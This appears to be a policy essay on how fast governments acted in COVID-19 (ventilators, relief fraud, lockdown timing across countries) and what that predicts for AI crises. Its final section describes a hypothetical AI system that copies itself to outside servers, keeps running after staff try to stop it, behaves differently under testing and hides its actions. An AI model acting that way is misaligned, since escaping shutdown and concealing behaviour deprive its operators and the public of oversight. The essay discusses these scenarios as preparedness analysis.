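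In mid-March, infections were doubling every three days. New cases in China had fallen sharply under lockdown, but nobody could be sure that a lockdown would work as well in Britain, so a chance well above 11% was reasonable. But the insurance came too late for the first wave. Meg Hillier, who chaired the Public Accounts Committee, said the country was "lucky" that the worst case had not happened before the machines arrived (BBC News, *Coronavirus*). The second wave was worse, but even at its peak in January 2021, only about 4,100 COVID-19 patients in the UK were on ventilators.

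The argument is weaker for the last 10,000 ventilators than for the first, because each additional batch would be needed only in a less likely disaster but would take just as many nurses to run.

### Did governments cut their orders?

On 15 April, a week after the estimate of need had fallen to 6,200 ventilators, the British government set its largest formal target of 18,000 by the end of the month and 30,000 by the end of June. It missed both dates and reached 30,000 in early August. Officials wanted a safety margin for a second wave, but the Public Accounts Committee found that the targets were not well matched to need.

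A lower target would have saved only part of the money, because the health department had already placed most of its orders. The Cabinet Office stopped work on the unfinished designs in May and June, paid about £11 million to cancel an order for 15,000 more Penlon machines, and recovered about £36 million, partly by selling spare components.

The US cut its ventilator orders by more, but later. It had ordered more than 187,000 for delivery by the end of 2020. In May the Associated Press reported that this was about twice what experts thought the country would need. At the end of August the government cancelled about 68,700 of them, more than a third.

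The Nightingales may have made it harder to get more useful capacity. In July 2020 the NHS asked for 10,000 permanent beds. The Treasury and the prime minister's office refused, partly because they wanted the NHS to make more use of the Nightingales, according to Dunton. Permanent beds would also have needed staff, so many might not have opened by winter, but they would have been close to specialists and equipment. Pritchard still defends the Nightingales as a last resort for patients who would otherwise have had no treatment.

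When the Omicron variant arrived in late 2021, NHS England planned eight much smaller "surge hubs" of up to about 100 beds, all on the grounds of existing hospitals. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems in the 4 nations* recommended in 2026 that governments plan extra hospital capacity together with the workforce to run it, and test those plans in pandemic exercises. A realistic exercise would require each hospital to name the nurses who would staff its extra beds and the wards they would leave.

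## What speed cost in fraud and wrong payments

When income support and business loans went to people who had no right to them, governments got nothing in return, whereas officials who ordered too many ventilators still received the equipment. On the loss view, relief was fast because governments accepted such losses in advance. If that is right, the fastest schemes should have lost the most, and proper checks should have caused long delays.

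### Fraud, error and generous rules

An improper payment is one that, because of fraud or error, an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount. Fraud is deliberate deceit, and error is an honest mistake by the claimant or the agency. Legal payments to people who did not need them do not count as either. For example, the National Audit Office reported that self-employed people who received British grants had average profits £2,217 higher in 2020–21 than the year before. A scheme with generous rules can have a low fraud rate even if it pays people who do not need the money, because they qualify without lying.

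### The official estimates

GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates fraud in American unemployment benefits at $100 billion to $135 billion between April 2020 and May 2023, or 11% to 15% of all benefits. GAO's staff checked a sample of payments against other federal records and scaled up the results. They flagged payments to people listed as dead and payments with several signs of fraud, The Washington Times (2023) reported. The Labor Department objected that this method overstated fraud. Its inspector general uses a higher figure, $191 billion out of $888 billion. Bloomberg Tax's *Labor Watchdog Finds $912 Million in Unpaid Unemployment Funds* describes the $191 billion as possible fraud, but it began as an estimate of all improper payments, so it also includes honest mistakes.

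The Small Business Administration (SBA) oversaw the Paycheck Protection Program and a separate programme of disaster loans and grants, which together paid out $1.2 trillion. The SBA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) estimated in *Report 23-09* (2023) that more than $200 billion, at least 17% of the total, went to potential fraudsters. Fortune (2023) gives the split as $136 billion of disaster aid and $64 billion of payroll loans. The OIG searched for warning signs, such as many applications from one internet address, and flagged 4.5 million of 22.1 million loans and grants.

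According to Good Morning America, the SBA replied that many of the flagged loans were false positives. Its own estimate was about $36 billion, counting only cases it still considered likely fraud after further review. The inspector general repeated the $200 billion figure in March 2025. Auditing a random sample of loans would have shown how many of the flags were false.

HMRC audited randomly chosen claims. Its *Error and fraud in the COVID-19 schemes* (2023) estimates that furlough, the self-employed grants and a restaurant discount scheme together lost £5.0 billion, with a 95% range of £3.3 billion to £7.3 billion, slightly more than HMRC's earlier estimate.

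HM Treasury's *Pursuing Recoveries and Preventing Reoccurrence* (2025), the final report of Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner Tom Hayhoe, puts fraud and wrong payments across all British pandemic spending at £10.9 billion, without giving a range. The head of the Public Sector Fraud Authority told MPs in July 2026 that this was an underestimate, because departments had not measured some of the risks, and Hayhoe said he would struggle to name an upper limit (Public Accounts Committee's *Work of the COVID Counter-Fraud Commissioner* (2026)). The total also leaves out the waste on protective equipment, because the government had meant to buy the equipment.

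| Programme | Estimated loss | Share of spending | What the estimate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US unemployment benefits | $100–135 billion | 11–15% | Likely fraud |
| US payroll loans | $64 billion | About 8% | Potential fraud |
| US disaster loans and grants | $136 billion | 33% | Potential fraud |
| UK furlough | £3.5 billion | 5.1% (3.0–7.8%) | Fraud and error |
| UK self-employed grants | £1.5 billion | 5.2% (4.2–6.3%) | Fraud and error |
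| UK Bounce Back Loans | Up to £2.8 billion | Up to 6% | Fraud and error, probably incomplete |

### How people got the money

Many of the new schemes relied on self-certification, meaning applicants declared themselves eligible and officials paid without checking. The British Bounce Back Loan Scheme lent small firms up to a quarter of their yearly turnover, capped at £50,000. Applicants stated their own turnover, and small companies did not have to publish figures that banks could check it against.

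In the US, criminals used stolen identities to claim a new federal unemployment benefit that covered self-employed people. For ordinary unemployment benefit, the state normally contacts the claimant's last employer, who can object if the claim is false. Self-employed people have no employer to contact, and until the end of 2020 applicants for the new benefit did not have to send proof of their past work. A thief could therefore claim with someone else's name and Social Security number, sometimes in several states at once. The benefit's improper payment rate was 35.9%, according to RealClearPolicy's *Up To $135 Billion In Pandemic Unemployment Fraud* (2023).

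Lenders had little reason to check borrowers closely. The US government guaranteed every payroll loan in full and let lenders rely on what borrowers certified. It also paid lenders a fee for each loan, which was initially 5% on smaller loans. For loans of up to $50,000 made in 2021, the fee became half the loan or $2,500, whichever was less. A lender earned $2,500 on a $20,000 loan and lost nothing if the borrower had no business.

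Governments also removed checks they could have made. The law that expanded the disaster loans barred the SBA from asking applicants for their tax returns, and Congress lifted the ban only in December 2020. In June 2025 the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, which oversees federal pandemic spending, traced $79 billion in payments to 1.4 million Social Security numbers that were potentially stolen or invalid, the Washington Examiner reported. The committee's *Fraud Prevention Alert* (2025) states in its title that vetting applicants before payment could have prevented these payments. A computer can check a number against government records in seconds, but agencies must already have legal permission and a working connection to those records.

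### The study of online lenders

In *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?* (2023), the finance researchers John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Prateek Mahajan looked for signs of false information in the payroll loan records. They used four main indicators:

- The business was of a type that must register with its state, but it did not appear in the register.
- Several businesses at one home address had received loans.
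- The loan implied unusually high pay. Since a loan covered two and a half months of payroll, yearly pay per worker was 4.8 times the loan divided by the number of workers. A one-person firm that borrowed $20,833 was therefore claiming to pay $100,000, the most that the programme would count.
- The business had reported a very different number of jobs when it applied for disaster aid.

Researchers flagged about 1.4 million loans as suspicious, worth about $64 billion. These were concentrated among certain online lenders, and the rate of suspicious lending by online lenders was four times as high in 2021 as at the start of the programme. Seven further measures showed a similar pattern. The government forgave suspicious loans about as often as others.

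The lenders replied that they had followed the SBA's rules and had served tiny firms, many of them home-based, that banks turned away. This is partly true. Sabrina Howell and colleagues found that Black-owned firms were considerably more likely than others to have borrowed from an online lender. But the register test covered only businesses that had to register, and the gap between lenders remained when Griffin and his co-authors compared similar loans in the same area and industry.

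None of the indicators proves fraud in a particular case. But the differences between online lenders suggest that automated lending did not have to be careless. A congressional inquiry found in 2022 that Blueacorn had received more than $1 billion in fees for processing loans and spent less than 1% of it on preventing fraud.

### Whether existing records reduced fraud

American direct payments are good evidence that using existing records limited fraud and wrong payments. The IRS paid people from its own tax records, so a thief usually had no application to fake. GAO reported in June 2020 that nearly $1.4 billion had gone to dead people, because the first payments went out without a check against death records. That was about half a percent of the money paid by the end of May.

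Furlough lost about ten times that share, because HMRC could not confirm from its payroll records that an employee had stopped working. About £2.3 billion of the £3.5 billion lost went to employers who claimed for staff who were still working. Organized criminals took less than 1% of the losses, probably because inventing an employee was hard. HMRC attributes more than half of the losses to error, so fraud alone cost only about 2% of spending.

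HMRC calculated the first grant for the self-employed from old tax returns, and losses were 3.3%. To direct later grants to people who needed them, it relied more on what claimants said. It asked them to confirm that they expected the pandemic to reduce their profits, and for the fifth grant also to report their turnover. Losses rose to 8.0% for the fourth grant and 14.1% for the fifth. Part of the increase may reflect better measurement, because HMRC audited random claims only for the last two grants. The economy was also reopening, so fewer people had a valid claim. Still, the test of expected profits became the scheme's largest source of loss.

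The estimated loss on Bounce Back Loans, up to 6%, probably misses much of the fraud, because nobody could easily measure how many borrowers had overstated their turnover. Its closeness to furlough's 5.1% is therefore weak evidence against the idea that records helped limit losses.

Contrary to the loss view, faster programmes did not generally have more fraud. The American benefit for the self-employed took longer to start than furlough or the direct payments, and its improper payment rate was much higher than either programme's losses. Those two programmes were faster and safer because they used the same records to pay people and to check them, which supports the preparation view.

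### When accepting losses did buy speed

The best evidence for the loss view comes from two British loan schemes that used many of the same banks. The first, the Coronavirus Business Interruption Loan Scheme, opened in March 2020. The government guaranteed 80% of each loan, so banks had money at risk and checked borrowers. The second, the Bounce Back Loan Scheme, had a 100% guarantee and minimal checks. It opened on 4 May, within two weeks of the chancellor proposing it to the business department. Banks approved more than £8 billion of Bounce Back Loans in the first week, compared with about £6 billion in seven weeks under the older scheme.

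The state-owned British Business Bank, which ran the scheme, warned ministers in writing on 2 May that the timetable left too little time for robust controls, but they formally ordered it to proceed. In its planning, HMRC had also expected furlough to lose 5% to 10% to fraud and error.

By September 2025, about 27% of Bounce Back lending was in default or arrears or had led to a claim on the guarantee, compared with 4% for the older scheme. Many of these borrowers were honest small firms that failed, so the gap is not a measure of fraud.

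But the scheme could have started just as fast with much less fraud. Banks could not check whether an applicant already had a loan elsewhere until 2 June, and the check became compulsory only on 25 June. A warning about inactive companies followed in July, after banks had paid out 69% of the money. Hayhoe thinks that an earlier check for multiple loans could have prevented hundreds of millions of pounds in losses. Officials could have opened the scheme on the same day and added the check within a week or two.

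### What a week is worth

Suppose that a scheme like furlough pays £28 billion in its first four months, roughly what HMRC's figures imply for spring 2020, and that:

- it protects 8 million jobs;
- a week's delay would destroy 1% of them, or 80,000;
- each lost job costs the country £10,000.

Paying a week sooner is then worth £800 million. If the government can recover a share *r* of what it loses, the extra loss it should accept is at most

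£800 million / (1 − *r*).

Without recovery, that is 2.9% of the £28 billion. HMRC's actual loss rate for the period was 5.4%, so a week's delay would have been worthwhile only if it had prevented more than half of the fraud and error. If the government recovers 26%, as HMRC has so far, it can accept an extra loss of about £1.1 billion, or 3.9%. But if a week's delay destroys only 0.1% of the jobs, the limit without recovery falls to £80 million, or 0.3%. The result depends mostly on how many employers could survive another week without help, which officials did not know in March 2020.

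The same arithmetic supports brief checks. HMRC took up to three days to screen a claim, and delaying everyone's first payment by three days would cost about £340 million on these assumptions. Screening blocked £430 million in claims across HMRC's three schemes and probably deterred others.

### Paying first and recovering later

The argument for paying first is that a government can reclaim money later but cannot easily revive a bankrupt firm. Most of the money also reached the right people, as Shea (2023) told Congress in *COVID-19 Key Elements of Fraud Schemes and Actions to Better Prevent Fraud*. But governments have recovered little of the money lost to fraud and wrong payments.

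The UK has recovered £1.8 billion of the £10.9 billion it lost to fraud and wrong payments. HMRC, the tax authority, recovered £1.3 billion of that, and other departments recovered the remaining £0.5 billion, about 8% of their losses. HMRC had investigators and data, and its £100 million taskforce brought in £693 million. But HMRC moved the work back into ordinary tax enforcement in 2023, because its staff could recover about four times as much per person on other work.

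The Washington Times (2026) reported that the US government had recovered only 5% of fraudulent unemployment payments. Some banks had tried to return suspicious money but could not find anyone to take it. More of the business aid came back, with nearly $30 billion seized or returned by June 2023.

Governments prosecuted very few people. By December 2024, the US Justice Department had charged more than 3,000 people and companies with pandemic relief fraud, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2025). Even if every case had concerned business aid, that would be about one for every 1,500 loans and grants the inspector general flagged. By early 2026, British enforcement over COVID loans had led to 2,940 director disqualifications and criminal outcomes against 86 people, according to HM Treasury's *Government Response to the Final Report of the Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner* (2026). Blocking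 companies from dissolving while they owed money was cheaper. About 70,000 firms dropped their plans to close, which may save up to £0.9 billion.

Late checks also hurt honest claimants. At the end of 2020 California stopped payments on about 1.1 million unemployment claims while it looked for fraud, and the state's Legislative Analyst later found that more than half were legitimate. People who had already waited weeks for their first payment lost their income again. Hayhoe found that the British public thought fraudsters were getting away with it, which could make people less willing to support fast, lightly checked relief next time.

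The British government has since extended the time limit for civil claims over COVID fraud from six years to twelve, although not for HMRC. Since April 2026, Treasury guidance has encouraged departments to set aside funding for recovering lost money when they start an emergency programme. In 2020, such funding could have paid for investigators while the evidence was fresh and before fraudsters had moved the stolen money abroad. The business department had only two counter-fraud staff at the start of the pandemic, according to Lord Agnew, a minister who resigned in 2022 over the government's handling of fraud.

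## What comparisons across countries show

Most of the evidence so far comes from a few rich countries, where several explanations often fit the same case. Comparing dozens of governments can help distinguish between these explanations. If capable states generally respond faster, governments with better administrations should have acted sooner in early 2020. If leaders mainly react to pressure and to one another, they should have acted soon after their neighbours did.

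### Effective governments closed schools later

*Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences* (Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit, 2021) compares how quickly governments in up to 31 European countries announced school closures and national lockdowns, covering announcements up to 1 April 2020. Because the virus reached countries at different times, the paper's main measure of speed is the number of confirmed cases on the day of the announcement. As a check, it also uses the number of days from the first case to the announcement.

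They measured government effectiveness with the World Bank's governance ratings. In simplified form, their model is

ln(cases at closure) = *α* + *β* × effectiveness + *γ* × population.

If a government's effectiveness rating is one standard deviation higher, the expected number of cases at closure is *e*^*β* times as large. For school closures, it was almost three times as large. If cases double every three days, they take about five days to triple, so the more effective governments were roughly five days slower to close schools.

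Countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index, which grades preparedness for disease outbreaks, also acted later, and those with newer pandemic plans did not act sooner. The pattern extends beyond Europe. *Democracy, State Capacity, and COVID-19 Related School Closures* (2020) covers up to 166 countries and finds that more effective governments took longer to close schools.

### Why they might have waited

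Toshkov and his co-authors suspect that false confidence slowed some governments' responses. Governments that trusted their hospitals and officials may have thought they could deal with an outbreak later, while those with weak health systems knew they could not take that risk. *The Effect of Health and Economic Costs on Governments' Policy Responses* (2021) supports this idea. It found that governments' expectations of their health systems' capacity delayed their responses, as did fear of the economic cost.

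The data on hospital beds conflict, however. In Europe, countries with more beds acted earlier, which is the opposite of what false confidence would predict. In a wider group of rich countries, Sebhatu and colleagues found that those with more beds acted later. When Toshkov and colleagues adjusted for hospital capacity, income and the date of the first case, a one-point difference in standardized effectiveness was still associated with about twice as many cases at closure. Confidence in hospitals is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though in one of the two adjusted models the association was significant only at the looser 10% level.

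Another possibility is that the virus reached the more effective governments first. Western European countries had to decide early, while those further east could watch what happened in Italy. In an article reposted by Almendron, Toshkov and his co-authors reply that Croatia and Estonia had cases by the end of February, and that tens of thousands of Romanians and Bulgarians were returning home from badly affected countries.

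The date of the first case is a poor guide to when an outbreak took off. Suppose two countries close their schools on the same day, and cases in both double every three days. If the outbreak took off six days earlier in one of them, that country will have four times as many cases at closure, so its government will look much slower.

Differences in testing can create the same illusion. A country that tests more will confirm more cases at any stage of its epidemic, and will probably find its first case sooner. *COVID-19 and the state* (Gisselquist and Vaccaro, 2021) found a strong correlation between state capacity and testing by November 2020 (0.79, where 1 is perfect). Both of the European study's measures of speed could therefore make capable governments look slower than they were, and the true delay may have been less than five days.

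The European study also tested more than twenty possible causes across 31 countries, so a few of its results could be due to chance. One plausible result is that governments with a separate health ministry acted earlier. Governments with a doctor as health minister or prime minister closed schools at about a quarter as many cases as other governments did, after adjustment. This fits the attention view, because a health ministry with no other responsibilities can give an epidemic more time, and a doctor may recognize the danger sooner.

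### Copying the neighbours

Sebhatu's team studied 36 members of the OECD from 15 January to 30 March 2020. Almost 80% of OECD countries adopted the same four measures within two weeks in March, although their epidemics and health systems differed widely. The team modelled the rate at which a country that had not yet adopted a measure would do so on a given day:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*βx*),

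where *h*₀ is a baseline rate and *x* stands for the country's circumstances, including how many others in its region had already acted. Each additional country in the region raised the rate by 32%, with a 95% range of 13% to 54%. Three of them would therefore make it about 2.3 times as high (1.32³). The country's own death rate was a poor predictor.

These results also favour the attention view over the task view, because governments closed schools on similar dates rather than a similar number of days after the virus arrived. Gisselquist and Vaccaro report that Germany closed schools 26 days after its fifth confirmed case, the UK after 37 days and Singapore after more than two months. Many poorer countries closed theirs before they had five confirmed cases.

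Governments can have good reason to copy their neighbours, since hospitals filling up across the border may warn of what is coming at home. Neighbours may also adopt similar policies because they often face the same wave of infection. Curini, Daniele and Stanig (2025), in *Decision-Making in the Dark*, tried to account for this with daily data on policy and the epidemic up to March 2022. They found that OECD countries followed their neighbours in tightening restrictions but not in relaxing them. If a shared epidemic were the only cause, we would expect neighbours to relax together too, so this is some evidence of real copying.

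ECAEF's *Policy emulation and government intervention*, a summary by one of the three, says that neighbours' strictness had roughly twice as much effect on a government's restrictions as deaths at home, and that governments copied the nearest countries rather than the most successful ones. It concludes that restrictions were probably too strict and lasted too long. Evidence of copying cannot establish that by itself, because a policy can be sound even if a government adopted it by copying its neighbours. The conclusion also fits ECAEF's general interest, as a free-market foundation, in limiting government.

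Findings differ on which countries copied others most. Sebhatu and colleagues found that stronger democracies were slower to act but more sensitive to what their neighbours did, while Curini and colleagues found more copying where institutions were weaker. Both findings could be right, because the first study covers only the initial rush of decisions and the second covers two years.

### Capacity and deaths

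During 2020, countries with more capable states reported more cases and deaths per person. But these countries also tend to be richer, have older populations and test more. In a study published by the UN research institute UNU-WIDER, Gisselquist and Vaccaro adjusted for these differences, as well as population density and region. They found that higher state capacity was associated with fewer cases, fewer deaths and a lower death rate among confirmed cases.

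The adjustment resolves the puzzle about deaths but not the one about speed. Countries with higher capacity tended to close schools later (a correlation of 0.58), but Gisselquist and Vaccaro did not adjust this result for other factors. They did adjust their analysis of how strict restrictions were, and found no clear relationship with capacity.

The effects of good government are also hard to separate from those of wealth. Dolan (2022), in *The puzzle of COVID and state capacity*, found a correlation of 0.87 between state capacity and income across 152 countries, and no significant simple relationship between capacity and infections or deaths. He argues that capacity has opposing effects on the figures. Capable states have better health systems, which save lives, but they also have more old people and count their deaths more accurately.

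Acting early did not guarantee a good result. Eastern European governments were among the quickest to act in the spring of 2020, but Toshkov and his co-authors say some became overconfident and imposed new restrictions too late that autumn. By Dolan's estimates, the region had more deaths than would be expected given its health systems and age structure.

Differences in trust are another reason not to treat early restrictions as a sign of success. In Europe, governments acted later where people trusted one another more. But the economists Besley and Dann found fewer excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in a normal year) in high-trust countries, and the pattern held among 22 rich democracies. People who trust one another may change their behaviour without an order, so a country that locked down late may still have responded early.

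### China's neighbours

In Asia, more capable governments acted sooner. Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan responded earlier than Thailand and Indonesia, mobilized more resources and used a wider range of measures while the risk was still low. Thailand and Indonesia mostly reacted to events and concentrated on their borders. *Effective COVID-19 Control* reports that Taiwan and Singapore had set up coordination across government before either had a confirmed case.

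Singapore was among the first to organize a response but among the last to close its schools, so it can look either very fast or very slow. A government that can find and isolate infected people has less need to close schools, so studies that measure speed by closures may count good preparation as delay. This could explain part of the European puzzle, but not the British case, because by mid-March the UK had neither closed its schools nor built enough testing capacity.

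*The pursuit of equity in COVID-19 policy and policymaking* reports that Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan had built surveillance and containment systems after SARS and MERS, so the Asian comparison doesn't establish that general capacity made their responses fast. *SARS-CoV-2 Wave Two Surveillance in East Asia and the Pacific* adds that Taiwan's single public insurer holds health records for the whole population. Like Britain's payroll data, these records were kept for an everyday purpose and became useful in the emergency.

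Vietnam is a useful test because it is much poorer than those three. Turner, Kwon and O'Donnell, in *State Effectiveness and Crises in East and Southeast Asia*, count both Vietnam and South Korea as successes, and Vietnam's extensive surveillance for cases worked well early on. This suggests that a country can be well prepared for one kind of emergency without having a rich or generally capable state.

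### The American states

Comparing US states avoids some of the differences between countries. In *State Capacity and COVID-19 Responses*, Auerbach, Lerner and Ridge (2024) estimated each state's capacity from results that almost any government would want, such as high literacy, low crime and low infant mortality. They left out the size of government because it depends partly on ideology.

States with higher capacity had fewer excess deaths from April to December 2020. By 1 April 2021 they had also distributed more vaccine per person and fully vaccinated a larger share of their people. These results held after adjusting for age, race and the governor's party. The vaccine result is especially useful because it measures delivery, while most of the international studies measure only when governments made decisions.

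Restrictions alone did not predict fewer deaths. They seemed to work only in high-capacity states, perhaps because those states could better enforce stay-at-home orders, but this result was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.07). Auerbach and colleagues illustrate the argument with two pairs of states, all of which had adopted the same five types of restriction.

| State | Capacity rank | Excess deaths, 2020 |
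|---|---|---|
| West Virginia | 24 | 4.6% |
| Mississippi | 50 | 13.8% |
| Massachusetts | 5 | 2.5% |
| New York | 26 | 13.1% |

Within each pair, the more capable state did better. But capacity leaves a lot unexplained, since New York's excess death rate was nearly three times West Virginia's even though the two states had almost the same rank.

The measure may also partly capture how healthy and well educated a state's people already were, because literacy and infant mortality depend on poverty and family circumstances as well as on government. The results did hold after adjusting for each state's economic output.

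### What a national score misses

A single score for a whole country can describe only how well its government works in general, not how well it does a particular task. The British government paid furlough claims within weeks in 2020 but took most of a year to build a large testing system, and its single effectiveness rating for that year could not have predicted both.

Even a score designed for epidemics can mislead. *COVID-19 public health and social measures* reports that Thailand scored 68.2 in the 2021 Global Health Security Index, South Korea 65.4, Singapore 57.4 and Vietnam 42.9. A government can also do well for most people and badly for some. *Navigating the dual dilemma between lives, rights and livelihoods* describes how Singapore responded quickly but overlooked its migrant workers, among whom infections then surged.

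The broad claim that capable states decide faster is therefore wrong, at least for lockdowns and school closures. The adjusted death rates and the American vaccine figures moderately support the claim that capable states deliver better. The Asian cases fit well with the narrower view that governments are fast where they already have the right system for the task.

The attention view fits the timing of restrictions well, because other countries' restrictions predicted when a government would impose its own better than deaths at home did. But none of these studies measured leaders' attention directly, and a government can copy a neighbour's lockdown much more easily than its laboratories.

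The evidence for the authority view is mixed. European countries with powerful regional governments acted later, as the view predicts, but coalition and minority governments were no slower than others. That may be because most governments had already given emergency powers to a small group of ministers. These studies don't test the loss view, because none of them recorded which governments had agreed in advance to accept waste or failure.

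A better test would record when many countries reached several milestones, such as the first wage payment, the first 100,000 virus tests and the first delivery of masks to care homes. Researchers could then see whether the same governments were fast at everything, or whether each was fast only at tasks for which it had a working system.

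## What the record predicts about an AI crisis

If governments act quickly mainly on tasks for which they already have a working system, their response to an AI crisis will probably be as uneven as their response to COVID-19. Three possible crises would test this prediction: a wave of cyberattacks by people using AI, an AI system acting outside its operators' control, and a sudden loss of many jobs to AI. Governments have dealt with emergencies like the first and third before, so they have more to build on in those cases than in the second.

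| Crisis | Urgent tasks | Who would do them | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Warn targets, repair software, keep payments working | Cyber agencies, software companies, central banks | Alert networks, bank supervision, emergency lending | Staff to install repairs at thousands of smaller organizations |
| System outside control | Confirm what it is doing, find copies, shut it down | The developer, cloud companies, security agencies | Developers' own monitoring, new reporting laws | Independent evidence, an agreed trigger, often a clear power to order a halt |
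| Mass job loss | Replace incomes, keep credit flowing, retrain people | Finance ministries, tax and benefit agencies, central banks | Payroll and tax records, benefit systems, emergency lending | Rules for long-term support, US benefit offices that can expand quickly |

### Cyberattacks and the Mythos warning

In April 2026 the US government responded to a cyber risk before anyone had suffered an attack. On 7 April the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find security flaws in software, but held back a broad release because of the danger. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks at the Treasury to warn them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

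Two advantages helped the officials act with no apparent delay. Many of the executives were already in Washington for other meetings, as the White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Anthropic had also been discussing the model's cyber abilities with the government, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The recognition lag therefore began before 7 April, and the public record doesn't show how long it was.

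Within ten days several banks were testing Mythos themselves. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said it had shown "a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed" (The Irish Times, *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, 2026). Some regulators doubted that countries would coordinate their response.

The preparation view explains the quick warning well, because Bessent and Powell already dealt with these banks and needed no new powers to talk to them. But the meeting did not oblige anyone to do anything, and software still has to be repaired after a warning. Small banks, hospitals and water companies have fewer engineers than JPMorgan, and their chief executives were not at the Treasury meeting. British officials had a similar problem in 2020, when they had to get protective equipment to care homes and GP surgeries as well as hospitals.

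Organizations can be slow to install even free software repairs. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself between computers, initially doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds. David Moore and colleagues calculated that year that it reached most vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Microsoft had released a repair six months earlier, but many organizations had not installed it. No official could have made a useful decision in those ten minutes. If AI helps attackers work at close to that speed, the outcome will depend almost entirely on what defenders did beforehand.

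Central banks could lend to banks that ran short of cash after an attack, using the kinds of programmes they opened within days in March 2020, but they could not restore a bank's lost records.

### A system outside its operators' control

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. For example, a company's AI system might copy itself to outside servers and keep working after staff tried to stop it. Officials would need to find out whether this had happened and where the copies were, and then someone would have to order a halt.

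Governments would get most of their evidence from the AI's developer. Somani and colleagues point out that detection relies on developers' own tests before release and their monitoring afterwards, with limited checking by outsiders. Models may also behave differently during testing. Public institutes in the UK and the US test some models, but mainly with the developers' agreement. If the developer's tests miss the problem, officials could know as little as American health departments did while they waited for a working virus test.

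New laws should shorten part of the recognition lag. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour limit from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). But a company cannot report an incident it hasn't noticed, and an AI system that hides its actions could delay detection by weeks. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers, but only from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An annual audit can find weak procedures but is unlikely to catch an incident as it happens.

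A report is useful only if the office that receives it can act. The EU has the clearest power, since its AI Act lets the Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the European market. This might not stop a company from running a model only inside its own offices in California. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the UK government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis.

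The US has a new body whose powers are unclear. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It had adopted a charter by 15 October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026) and then told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). It has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

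On the authority view, this arrangement would not be expected to move very fast. The task force has a direct line to the president, as Bingham had to the prime minister, but Bingham also had a budget and one clear goal. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) notes that Trump did not say what powers the force would have when he announced it. Its four leaders all have other demanding jobs. AI companies had also just signed a voluntary accord under which they would effectively police themselves, according to the Associated Press account in Fortune.

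Once someone has the power and the will to act, the shutdown could be quick. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access within minutes, but nobody can do that for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

A shutdown would also interrupt every business and hospital that used the model, so officials would worry about false alarms. Suppose that a halt costs £100 million a day and investigators need five days to find out whether the alarm is real. If a real incident would do £20 billion of damage and a halt would prevent all of it, halting makes sense whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds

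£0.5 billion ÷ £20 billion = 2.5%.

An official who expects ten times as much blame for a false alarm as for a delay would wait until that chance reached about 91%. Between the two figures, the official would wait even though a halt would be better for the public. On the loss view, one remedy is to agree in advance that some false alarms are acceptable and to decide who will compensate the customers.

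### Sudden mass job loss

Governments are better equipped to replace lost wages. Within weeks, British officials could see from HMRC's payroll returns that employment was falling. In spring 2020, the government received several times the usual number of new claims for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, and paid most of them on time.

If 5% of Britain's roughly 30 million payroll employees lost their jobs, 1.5 million people would need help, far fewer than furlough supported. In the US, 5% would be about 8 million people, less than half the nearly 19 million unemployment claims of April 2020 but at least eight times the number in February 2020. State offices that still have their old systems would probably fall behind again.

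Furlough would be the wrong scheme for job losses caused by AI. It kept jobs open until workplaces could reopen, but a company that has replaced its accountants with software doesn't expect to need them back. Workers might need support for years while they trained for something else, and no system that worked in 2020 was designed for that. Emergency lending would also help less, because companies that cut jobs to save money may have plenty of cash.

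Eligibility rules could also cause delay. A payroll record shows that someone has left a job, but not why. If a government offered special help only to people who had lost their jobs to AI, officials would have to investigate individual dismissals, and employers and workers would often disagree about the cause. Covering everyone who lost a job would be much faster, but some of the money would go to people whom AI had not affected.

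The longest delay might be in recognizing the crisis. COVID-19 closed workplaces across whole countries within days. AI might instead reduce hiring a little each month, while economists argue about how much of the fall came from interest rates or an ordinary recession.

### What each view predicts

The five views predict different lags for these crises. The entries below are rough judgements from the cases of 2020.

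| View | Cyberattacks | System outside control | Mass job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Warnings within days, repairs over months | Weeks or months, because most of the machinery is new | First payments within weeks, retraining much later |
| Authority | Days where an agency can order repairs, longer where it can only advise | Days where someone can order a halt, weeks where lawyers must first find a power | Weeks after a finance ministry gets a clear mandate |
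| Task | Hours for warnings, months for repairs | Minutes to hours for a hosted model, no full recall for a downloaded one | Weeks for payments, years for retraining |
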